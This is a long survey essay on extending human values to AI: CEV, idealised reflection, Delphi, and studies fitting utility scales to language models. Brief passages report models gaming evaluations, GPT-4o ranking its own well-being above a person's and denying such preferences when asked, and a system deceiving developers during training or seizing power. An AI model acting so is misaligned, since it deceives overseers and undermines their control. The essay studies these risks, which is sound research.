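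The conclusion also describes what happens when nobody seriously tries to find and create the best future. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for those few. Moorhouse and MacAskill think some people may pursue the best future well enough, and trade successfully enough with everyone else, to achieve a good part of what is possible. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

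## Extending human judgement through idealised reflection

If leaving one thing off a list of values can ruin the future, it is risky to treat any list as final. An alternative is to specify a method for inferring what people value from what they would judge if they knew more and thought longer and better. This *idealised reflection* could in principle answer questions that nobody has faced yet. But someone still has to decide what counts as better thinking, and that decision may determine the answers.

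### What the proposal extrapolates

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces its proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls this informed wish Fred's *volition*. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a very powerful AI system would model people's minds, predict how their wishes would change if the people were improved in four ways, and act where the changed wishes agree.

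The first improvement is knowing more, which corrects mistakes like Fred's. The second is thinking faster, which includes reaching the conclusions a person would reach after another week of thought, as well as simple increases in intelligence.

The third is being more the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and claims he is protecting others, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

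The last improvement is to imagine that people had grown up further together. People form their views partly by talking to one another, so the system has to model their conversations and influence on each other, not just what each would conclude alone.

Three measures show how far to trust the result. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. Fred would accept a short-distance result at once and a medium-distance one after a long education, but he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one but complain if they didn't.

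### When people's wishes conflict

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might block a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about, especially when the result lies far from what people can understand today. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

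Yudkowsky expects some conflicts to disappear because they rest on factual errors or poor reasoning. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Where humanity's course is still unpredictable, the system should leave options open. If it finds too little agreement to act on, it should shut down safely rather than force an answer.

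People could also agree on something cruel. Yudkowsky considers that only 20 per cent of people might turn out to be kind. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with a computer create sentient beings and torture them, or might vote to exclude the kind minority. Yudkowsky rejects a bill of rights as a safeguard, because programmers who wrote one would be imposing their own values on everyone and would get some of the rights wrong.

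The remaining safeguard is a *Last Judge*, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. That person could easily reject a good future. Yudkowsky suggests that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

Some readers would have preferred to give each person their own extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky replies that a collective procedure could later hand control to individuals. A system built around individuals, he argues, could not revise the rules that govern how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

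### Avoiding a fixed list

CEV is a response to programmers who want to give an AI system a few moral principles. Suppose human values have 245 components and the programmers' list covers ten. Even if they described those ten perfectly, the system would ignore the other 235. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems show how harmful such omissions can be.

A complete list could also become outdated. People once regarded slavery as normal, and later generations may be as shocked by something people do now as we are by slavery. Yudkowsky intends CEV to anticipate such regrets, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

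The procedure can replace itself. Yudkowsky calls it an *initial dynamic*, meant to find out what procedure people would want instead. The replacement might not extrapolate wishes at all. The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right, as long as their first version can detect its own faults.

Two good-enough versions might still lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. Yudkowsky accepts this, provided that people end up somewhere nice to live. This is a larger concession than it sounds, because Anna and Ben might each approve of their own final procedure, yet Anna's could lead to a future that Ben finds poor.

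### The procedure as a proxy

Any real system would have to act on an estimate of what people would conclude. If G is the value people would place on an outcome after reflecting well, and M is the value the system predicts, then the error X includes every mistake in the system's models of people and of good reflection. X can still be large in a program called a volition extrapolator. Yudkowsky's deliberately silly example is a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

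Any search among procedures introduces optimisation pressure. Yudkowsky would let the system try more than one definition of what humanity "wants" until it finds one that gives a coherent answer. But coherence is a proxy, and a definition under which everyone became apathetic might score well on it. Yudkowsky therefore restricts the search to a few variants, has the system accept an adequate answer instead of seeking the most coherent one, and asks a Last Judge to check the result.

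Programmers who reject the outcome and start again also apply optimisation pressure. Yudkowsky would allow them three attempts, which gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits and come much closer to letting them choose the future they liked best. Limiting the attempts works like using a small n in best-of-n. Yudkowsky also suspects that people would want the system to provide emergency help and leave them to decide the rest of their future, which would reduce the pressure further.

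### Human judgement outside its usual range

None of these rules helps if human judgement fails under the conditions of reflection. The AI safety writer Wei Dai raised this problem in December 2018, in two posts listed under *Human-AI Safety* on the discussion site LessWrong. Machine-learning models often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People may judge sensibly only within a small range of possible situations, and badly in the situations all around it.

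An AI system sincerely trying to help could push people out of that region. It might give them power faster than they could mature morally, or offer them something far more addictive than today's video games. By searching for whatever people would most approve of, it might in effect search for adversarial examples to their values.

Suppose that one moral argument in a thousand is wrong but more convincing than any sound one. Someone who hears ten arguments has a 1 per cent chance of hearing one of these. If a system generates a thousand arguments and presents the most convincing, the chance that this argument is wrong rises to 63 per cent.

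Other systems might manipulate people on purpose. Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage, because they can easily check whether a target has adopted the intended values. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which is much harder. People could protect themselves by avoiding all outside contact, but would then lose the conversations that help their morals develop.

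A researcher who replied to Dai thought that explicit reasoning makes people safer than the comparison suggests. People know something about the limits of their knowledge, so they should be able to recognise a strange case and distrust their first reaction. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in, while image classifiers can fail on pictures very similar to their training data.

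Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can fail in the same direction, as when people reason towards a conclusion they already want. Dai suggested that Nazism and cults may be cases in which people exploited such failures in others. The researcher added that inputs which fool one image classifier often fool others with different designs, so combining several classifiers gives little protection.

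The reply is more convincing about strange cases than about manipulation, because a manipulative argument does not have to look strange. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described flattering chatbots as objective, so they had no obvious reason to suspect them.

Another reader thought that gut reactions protect people from the dangers of reflection. A person's theory of society might require killing a whole class of people, and a feeling that this is wrong might be all that stops them. Dai replied with a case that is hard to judge by gut reaction. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that creatures that seem sentient have evolved in the game. May the player shut it down? Does it matter whether the player saves the game first, or whether identical creatures are living in another copy? But leaving the game running might waste resources that could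 do more good elsewhere. Dai later suggested using intuition and reasoning as safety checks on each other, which seems right for the mass killing but offers little guidance about the game.

Dai's own proposal was that an AI system could take its goal from idealised people who reflect in a safe and familiar virtual environment, where nobody could manipulate them. Simulating this would take too much computing power at first, so the system would learn from real people in the meantime. If real people's values became corrupted, a more powerful system could later work out what the idealised people would conclude.

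The researcher objected that sheltered people might judge badly because they lacked experience. For example, the journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique, but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it. Other participants answered that idealised people could choose their own conditions and, once they were ready, seek out any experience they thought would improve their views.

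This answers the objection that idealised people must be sheltered, but only if they can already tell which experiences would improve their judgement and which would distort it. They might also avoid a painful experience for their own sake, even if real people needed them to have it. One participant pointed out that idealised people might conclude they were in a simulation and behave differently as a result.

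### Questions that values have not settled

Dai's comparison suggests that people could be wrong about strange cases. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *morally underdefined* for cases in which current human values may not determine an answer. One of his examples is a technology that copies human minds into computers imperfectly. It might end death and most suffering, but the copies might have altered personalities, or lose every memory more than a year old and have to look up their past in stored videos. People have never had to decide how much a person can change before survival stops being worth having.

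Armstrong compares this to the American constitution before the Civil War. The constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had settled whether the president could use force to prevent it. Lincoln and his predecessor extended the existing precedents in different ways.

In such cases, a huge benefit may come with a huge loss. Armstrong worries that people might create a vast population of barely worthwhile lives and only then discover an argument against doing so. Careful reflection beforehand could reveal such an argument. But if their values leave the question open, reflection would have to add something to those values, and different ways of reflecting might add different things.

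### Which idealisation has authority?

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the philosophical view behind such proposals, which is that something is valuable for you if, and because, you would value it after some process of idealisation. Carlsmith regards this view as something like a best guess about what value is, but finds three problems with it: circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

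Choosing a process of idealised reflection by asking what a person's idealised self would choose is circular, because we need a process to determine who that self is. Yudkowsky proposes starting with something that does not presuppose wisdom, such as knowing more, then asking the better-informed self what wisdom is, and repeating until the answer stops changing. This removes the circularity, but the final answer may still depend on the starting point.

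The result of idealised reflection is indeterminate because several processes look equally reasonable. One version of you might spend fifty years reading philosophy, while another raises children or lives among people from many cultures. Each would be better informed than you are, and they might value different things. A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that even the simplest idealisation involves a value judgement, because people have conflicting desires and the first step may strengthen some at the expense of others. The same happens in groups, where an early change of rules can shift the balance of power and affect every later decision.

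If all the reasonable processes agreed, their result would have some authority, because the choice between them would no longer matter. *On the limits of idealized values* concludes that without strong empirical assumptions, such as that the processes would agree, idealisation cannot supply the privileged standard that some people hope for. You might still give one process authority by choosing to follow it, but you would be making that choice as the person you are now.

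Someone who always tries to do what their ideal self would want is passive about their values, because they treat them as facts to discover. Carlsmith thinks people also have to create themselves, often before any ideal self could advise them.

The objection is weaker against CEV than against the philosophical view, because Yudkowsky denies that CEV has any moral authority. People would be free to disagree with it and keep their own opinions. It is supposed to be a fair way of using great power when nobody is wise enough to use it alone. But it would still exercise that power over people who disagree. One early reader was uncomfortable that it could coerce them, and Yudkowsky could offer only the Last Judge in response.

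### Evolutionary debunking as a test

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) discuss arguments that could lead people to give up many of their values. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In *evolutionary debunking arguments*, natural selection plays the role of the pill, because it favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct.

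Some of these arguments target particular values, such as egoism, a belief in retribution, or a preference for our own species, while others target all moral values at once. If an argument against all moral values succeeded and left no way to correct them, nobody could reasonably guess what values an AI system should have. Telling it to follow "the true moral theory" would not help, because the judgement that it should do so would also be open to doubt.

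These arguments are very controversial. Some philosophers think they prove too much, because they would also undermine beliefs that nobody is willing to give up. Even if the arguments are unsound, they matter for CEV because well-informed people might accept them. Treating morality as a product of human attitudes does not avoid the problem either. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would abandon the belief if they knew its evolutionary history and reflected fully. If moral truth depends on what survives such reflection, that history is evidence against the belief.

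Debunking arguments could also change whose preferences count. People might decide to ignore preferences rooted in hostility to outsiders, or to stop excluding those of digital minds. Dale and Saad suggest that a proposal for aligning AI is incomplete if it cannot handle these arguments. They favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence.

It is hard to tell whether a system has passed this test. A system that led people to abandon their preference for their own species might have brought about moral progress comparable to the abolition of slavery, or it might have found an argument that exploits a weakness in human reasoning. People would be equally convinced in both cases. Yudkowsky's rules about distance offer some protection, since they give incomprehensible conclusions much more power to prevent things than to bring them about. But debunking arguments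 are quite easy to understand, so a revision based on one might count as medium-distance and take full effect.

### Convergence, disagreement and dependence on the path

Reflection could turn out in three ways, which differ in whether the person or the route makes a difference.

| Result | One person, different routes | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Same conclusion | Same conclusion |
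| Stable disagreement | Same conclusion | Different conclusions |
| Dependence on the path | Different conclusions | Varies with the routes they take |

A small model shows how the order of arguments could change the conclusion someone reaches. A person is dividing 10 units of resources between satisfaction and positive emotion, and at first weights them equally. One argument moves the weight on satisfaction halfway towards 100 per cent, and another moves it halfway towards zero. If the person hears the argument for satisfaction first, the weight goes from 50 to 75 and then to 37.5 per cent. In the opposite order, it goes from 50 to 25 and then to 62.5 per cent. If value is proportional to resources, the person spends everything on emotion in the first case and everything on satisfaction in the second. If the person keeps going over both arguments in turn, the weight ends up alternating between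 about 33 and 67 per cent, so the allocation still depends on which argument came last.

To find out which result is likely, researchers could recruit people with opposed views, present the same arguments to separate groups in different orders, and give everyone plenty of time. If the order still predicted people's conclusions once they had heard every argument, reflection would depend on the path. If only their original views predicted their conclusions, that would suggest stable disagreement. People would converge only if both effects faded. The groups would have to be separate because people who talk to each other may agree under social pressure or follow a persuasive early speaker. Yudkowsky's condition of growing up further together could therefore increase agreement while hiding its dependence on the path.

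Existing evidence does not show whether reflection would lead people to the same values. In the survey by Caviola and colleagues, people who thought for longer moved towards the total view of population ethics, but a single period of thought cannot show where their views would eventually settle. Moral views have changed greatly over history, but history has happened only once, so nobody can see where a different course would have led. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) makes rather strong assumptions about convergence and coherence. Yudkowsky did not expect reflection to reveal one grand moral theory, and thought people would probably have to settle some questions by choosing an answer.

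Convergence would not prove that people were right, because evolution could have given everyone the same bias, one that survives careful reflection. Similarly, a proxy and a gold reward model can share an error that no comparison between them reveals. To find such a bias, researchers would need evidence about where the shared judgement came from, which debunking arguments are meant to provide.

If reflection converges on one answer, an AI system could act on it, though with some caution in case the answer rests on a shared error. If disagreement is stable, the system would have to look for ways to share or trade, like those that help Anna and Ben. If the answer depends on the path of reflection, someone has to choose the path, and a system that presented its own choice as humanity's wish would mislead people about who had decided.

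### Requirements that people can check now

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also want AI systems to follow people's aspirations rather than the preferences they reveal by clicking and rating. They object that CEV cannot be used until someone has solved the whole problem of extrapolation. They propose instead a fixed minimum standard, or "floor", under which a system aims for competence and must remain accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it can adapt to different cultures and to reasonable disagreements, such as over how to balance economic growth against conservation.

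Researchers can check each requirement without relying on users' approval. They can compare a model's forecasts with what happens, and judge a business plan by whether the business succeeds. For honesty, they can test whether the confidence a model expresses matches its internal probabilities. Lawfulness here means supporting rules that apply predictably to everyone, which excludes helping with fraud or bribery. If a system cannot meet all the requirements, it can refuse the task.

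Kazeev and Phan point out that "knew more" and "thought faster" already presuppose accuracy and competence, so half of their floor makes explicit something that CEV needs anyway. They depart from CEV over honesty. A system following CEV would tell a kindly lie if idealised people would approve of it, whereas the floor rules out the lie however strongly they would approve, even if it would help a patient keep to a treatment.

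Kazeev and Phan accept that their floor comes from a particular cultural tradition, but argue that events can prove a forecast wrong whatever a population prefers. This is an advantage over predicting what people would want after fifty years of reflection. But the checks are still proxies, and a system could learn to pass a test of honesty without being honest in general. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that systems may game evaluations, though they note that a system can flatter a human rater but not an outcome.

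The floor also settles fewer moral questions than they suggest. They cite support for hitting children as discipline as a widespread value that AI should not simply adopt, and they count over 130 jurisdictions where the practice is lawful at home. An accurate and honest system would tell parents about the harm to children's development. To advise against the practice, it would also have to judge that this harm outweighs whatever the parents hope to gain, and none of the four requirements supplies that judgement. Armstrong's imperfect copies of human minds raise the same difficulty. A competent, accurate, honest and lawful system could describe exactly what each copy would lose and still be unable to advise anyone whether to make the exchange.

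## Machines that learn moral judgement from human examples

Idealised reflection is an attempt to predict what people would conclude after far more thought than anyone has given. A more modest approach is to train a model on judgements people have already made, or to work out which values an existing model has picked up from human writing. Such a model is like Alexander's child, who learned the word "happy" from clear examples and then had to apply it to a Finn and a Costa Rican. It may agree with people on familiar cases but judge strange ones differently from how they would. And if people would judge the strange cases wrongly, a model that imitated them perfectly would be wrong too.

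### Delphi

Delphi is a language model that predicts how people judge short descriptions of situations. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.7 million examples, mostly about everyday life. The judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The team generated many of the examples from existing ones, so people made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements. For example, they used "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to create a second example, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi learns to reject.

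Delphi classifies a situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a comment such as "it's rude". On situations it had not seen in training, it scored 92.8 per cent. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent, or 82.8 per cent with examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples. The test was fairly lenient. Three people judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority decided, so an answer could pass even if the judges would have answered differently. Most familiar cases also seem easy. With a thousandth of the training data, Delphi reached 86.9 per cent on a related measure, and the rest of the data raised this only to 93.2 per cent.

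The team tested Delphi on new combinations by writing 259 situations that add a context to a simple action. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Its rating moved in the same direction as people's every time, and by the same amount in 74.5 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that Delphi can extend human judgements to situations slightly different from the examples it learned from.

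The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public tested it on more extreme cases. The site had received over four million queries by the time Jiang, Hwang and colleagues revised their early account, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also rated spending either $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as "okay", and gave a disapproving answer only at $15 billion.

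Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make, for example when judging "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Its training data contained few such trade-offs. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi also struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. An answer about running a red light in an emergency is harder to mark right or wrong, since many people would excuse the act.

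Small changes of wording also affected Delphi's answers. The team gave it 8,094 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them, and with about 6 per cent of those concerning economic position. It disagreed with only 0.2 per cent of the statements when they were reworded to say that people *should* have the right. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because a reader can take the original wording as a claim about how the world is.

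### Repairs and critics

The team tried two repairs. Retraining Delphi with people's corrected answers to about 78,000 public queries roughly halved its disagreements about rights, to 0.7 per cent. The second repair combined Delphi with written rules, such as "do not kill". The combined system splits a query into parts, collects a verdict on each from Delphi and the rules, and selects the overall judgement with the fewest contradictions. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's verdict is positive on achieving a greater good but negative on mass genocide, the rule against killing applies, and the final verdict is negative. This repair raised accuracy on morally charged trick questions by 3.7 per cent but lowered it on ordinary ones by 2.0 per cent. Both repairs depend on someone foreseeing or noticing what is missing, which is hardest for cases nobody has thought of.

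*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raises the more basic objection that Delphi needs a representative sample of moral situations, but that it is unclear what would make a sample representative. It adds that many of Delphi's judgements are not moral ones. These include its answers that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad" and that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee.

Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by citing psychologists who see no clear line between moral norms and social conventions. They present Delphi as a description of what certain people judge, without endorsing those judgements, and say it is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. This is a fair reply to the charge that Delphi prescribes morality, but it does not answer the objection about sampling, because a description of how people judge also needs a representative sample of the things they judge.

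### Reading a scale of value from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in 23 existing language models that nobody had trained for the purpose. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each question, the model had to choose between two outcomes by answering "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. If a model always answered "A" whichever outcome came first, they counted it as indifferent between the two outcomes.

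They then fitted a single scale to each model's choices. The method assumes that a model behaves as if it drew a value for each outcome from a normal distribution and picked the outcome with the higher draw. If outcome x has mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and y has mean μᵧ and variance σᵧ², then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the square root equals 1, a gap of 0.5 between the means predicts that the model will choose x 69 per cent of the time, and a gap of 1 predicts 84 per cent. Fitting adjusts the means and variances until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones. Reward models turn comparisons into scores in much the same way, but their comparisons usually come from people.

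The scales fitted larger models better. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, was below 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched the option highest on their fitted scale more than 60 per cent of the time. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. But a model can have coherent values that people don't share.

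To compare goods, they asked about different quantities of each and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity. Two quantities of different goods are worth the same where their curves have the same height. On this measure, GPT-4o would exchange about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also placed its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

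### How modest choices become extreme exchange rates

Suppose a model chooses between saving people in two countries, A and B, and the square root in the formula is always 1. The model is indifferent between saving one person in A and one in B. It prefers saving ten people to saving one 76 per cent of the time in A and 82 per cent of the time in B. None of these answers is alarming. They give curves of about 0.3 ln(N) for A and 0.4 ln(N) for B. The curves are equal when the number saved in A is the number saved in B raised to the power of 4/3.

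| People saved in B | Equally valued number in A | People in A per person in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 100 million | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 |

The model never answered a question about more than ten people. Everything below the second row follows from a six-percentage-point difference in how often it preferred ten lives to one, and from the assumption that the curves keep their shape. Mazeika and colleagues checked the shape and left out goods for which the curve fitted badly, but a good fit to the quantities in the questions does not show that the curve holds for much larger ones.

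Exchange rates can be large even without such an extension. If the curves for two countries have the same slope, a rate of ten to one means only that the model chooses one life in the favoured country over one in the other as often as it chooses ten lives over one within the same country. That is 76 per cent of the time if the slope is 0.3, but if the slope is 1, the same preference gives a rate of only two to one. A high rate may therefore come from strong favouritism or from low sensitivity to the number of lives. People would produce strange rates by this method too, given the evidence that they will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

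The logarithm also affects how models score gambles. Mazeika and colleagues report that the larger a model is, the closer its score for a gamble tends to be to the average of the outcomes' scores. With logarithmic scores averaged this way, saving 1,000 people for certain scores the same as a coin toss between saving a million people and saving one, although the coin toss saves about 500 times as many people on average.

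### Different formats and different tasks

Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels of their questions, and also placed the question after a long extract of unrelated programming work. The rankings hardly changed. The main criticism concerns the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, using a four-point scale and a five-point scale with a neutral middle option. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but answered "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

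This result makes it hard to describe the exchange rates as what GPT-4o "really" values, but it does not show that they are noise. If a country's name only broke ties, it should stop mattering once one option saves several times as many lives, and a rate of ten to one implies that it still mattered. The neutral answer might also be a polite reply that the model learned in training and does not follow elsewhere. Researchers would have to observe what models do when given a task to find out which answer matters.

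Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, came closer to this by placing the choices inside a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, including the recent Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let each model reason before it chose. The broad ordering of different kinds of outcome stayed the same, but rankings of similar outcomes varied a lot, and exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. In the example above, with a slope of 0.3, the exchange rate changes by that much if the model picks one country over the other 61 per cent of the time instead of 50, so even a modest effect of context on choices can make exchange rates unreliable.

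The models also ranked 15 countries on traits such as having "cooler people" or being more democratic. Changing the task altered the ranking significantly in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33 significant changes in 60 comparisons, and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least, with 15. So the finding that larger models are more coherent does not mean that their values are more fixed. A capable model may produce one very consistent ranking in news articles and a different, equally consistent one in video scripts.

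Another replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted scales to a median of about 9,100 forced choices for each model and type of outcome. It reports a gap between these values and what models do, which is a reason not to use a fitted scale to predict behaviour.

### Consistency within one moral outlook

A model whose answers vary this much may not have a single way of extending moral judgements. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested this in *Incoherent by Design?* with four scenarios. In one, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child says he is at the shops. For each scenario they wrote three prompts that stressed duties, three that stressed consequences and three that stressed virtues. They put all 36 prompts to three fairly small open models, which gave 108 answers.

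AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, with symbols for what is obligatory or permissible. The team then compared every pair of answers within each set of three and counted the contradictions.

| Prompts stress | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | 2 of 12 pairs | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 25% |
| Consequences | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 19% |
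| Virtues | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 8% |

The paper gives overall figures of 22 per cent for consequences and 14 per cent for virtues, but its entries average 19 and 8 per cent. Its headline contradiction rate of up to 78 per cent comes from the dementia scenario with prompts about duty, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. The rate across the whole study is 18 per cent.

Even that may be too high, because the prompts in a set did not always ask the same question. One dementia prompt called the lie a violation of duty and asked, "Is this morally correct?" Another asked the same about telling the truth. In the paper's worked example, Llama replied to both with a cautious discussion of honesty and compassion. The team counted the replies as conflicting because one based the decision on motives and consequences, while the other called for weighing honesty against harm. Most readers would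 probably find the two answers vague but compatible.

A pair about library funding is more convincing. Llama's first answer was that funding small rural branches was morally correct. After a prompt about efficiency, its answer was that favouring the busy branches could be justifiable. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that they used few scenarios and that translation into logic loses nuance. They argue that a model needs to be consistent before anyone can align it with a set of values. Their results better support the claim that small models follow the slant of a question than the claim that models in general lack stable principles.

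### Matching people, extending their judgements and being right

These experiments are most informative about familiar cases, where how well models match people's answers depends on the task. Delphi closely matches the population whose judgements it learned from on short everyday situations. *Randomness, Not Representation* found much poorer agreement on questions from an international opinion survey when models were prompted to answer as people from particular countries would. With one kind of prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. Prompts optimised for the purpose reduced this to 1.9 times.

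There is much less evidence about whether models extend judgements as people would. The Delphi study compares a model with people directly on 259 situations, but these concern matters such as mowing the lawn at night. The work on exchange rates and consistency compares models with themselves or with each other. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match a "citizen assembly", which raised its agreement with the assembly on held-out questions from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But another language model played all the citizens, so the result shows that values can transfer between models, but not whether any people hold those values.

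Comparing a model's answers to classic moral dilemmas with people's answers just once would mean little, because the model's answers can vary widely between tests. In the trolley problem, one can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, one has to push someone into its path to save the five. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier test of both and confirmed that OpenAI's reasoning models recommended saving the five more often than GPT-4o did. But GPT-4o recommended it in 30 per cent of answers to the trolley problem, against 42 per cent in the original study, and in 14 per cent nine days later with the same prompt. On the footbridge version, o3-mini gave no usable answer 89 per cent of the time.

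A better test would give people and models the same unusual dilemmas, in several wordings and on several dates, and measure how often people agree with each other. If two randomly chosen people agree on 70 per cent of the dilemmas, a model that agrees with a random person 70 per cent of the time is doing as well as another human. Researchers would have to decide whether the model should imitate people's first reactions or their considered answers, since Caviola and colleagues found that reflection changed people's views about large populations. For some cases there may be no fact about how people in general would extend their judgements, only facts about how particular individuals would.

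No such test could show that people's moral judgements are right. A model trained on the judgements of a slave-owning society might match them perfectly, extend them to new cases as its members would, and defend slavery. Of these experiments, the one that tested Delphi on human rights comes closest to checking whether judgements are right, but it relied on the researchers' assumption that everyone has the rights listed in the Universal Declaration, which is a good assumption but did not come from the data.

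### Concepts that are not quite human

Carlsmith argues that a model might be safe even if it fails to extend human concepts exactly. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which claims that AI systems built with current methods will have alien drives and that these will lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives will be alien, and accepts value fragility for the sake of argument, but he argues that developers could aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. The concepts behind those refusals would only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the systems actually meet.

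Carlsmith imagines one system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If honesty stops the first system from lying to gain power, schmonesty can stop the second, provided both concepts rule out the same dangerous lies. People's concepts of honesty also differ in far-fetched cases, yet people still manage to trust each other.

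The argument relies on a difference between classifying and maximising. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably even if, as with the face detector, the image it scores highest looks nothing like a cat. Carlsmith thinks a constraint such as honesty works more like a classifier, because the system has to reject dishonest actions but doesn't have to find the most honest one. Delphi is a small example of a flawed concept in limited use. Jiang and colleagues used it to choose among a story generator's candidate sentences, and human raters found the resulting stories kinder and fairer, with no loss in language quality.

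The more plans a system considers in its search for profit, the more likely it is to find one that is dangerously dishonest but passes the filter for schmonesty, just as a search through many moral arguments is more likely to turn up one that is wrong but convincing. Carlsmith counts this among the main difficulties, and notes that it would also affect a system with perfectly human concepts, because even a correct rule against lying leaves open other ways to seize power. The argument therefore also depends on limiting what the system can do, so that there are few dangerous plans for it to find.

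If the constraint is weighted too lightly, a large enough gain will outweigh it, and if it is weighted too heavily, the system may become too cautious to be useful. A system might also behave well in training just to mislead its developers, who could then infer little from its record about what it will do later. If a system has learned strange concepts, its behaviour in new situations is harder to predict, even if most of that behaviour turns out to be harmless.

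Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict and whose work they can still check. Such systems might help find better ways to control their successors. For systems much more capable than people, Carlsmith calls relying on alien drives "extremely dangerous" and wants developers to move quickly to methods that avoid it.
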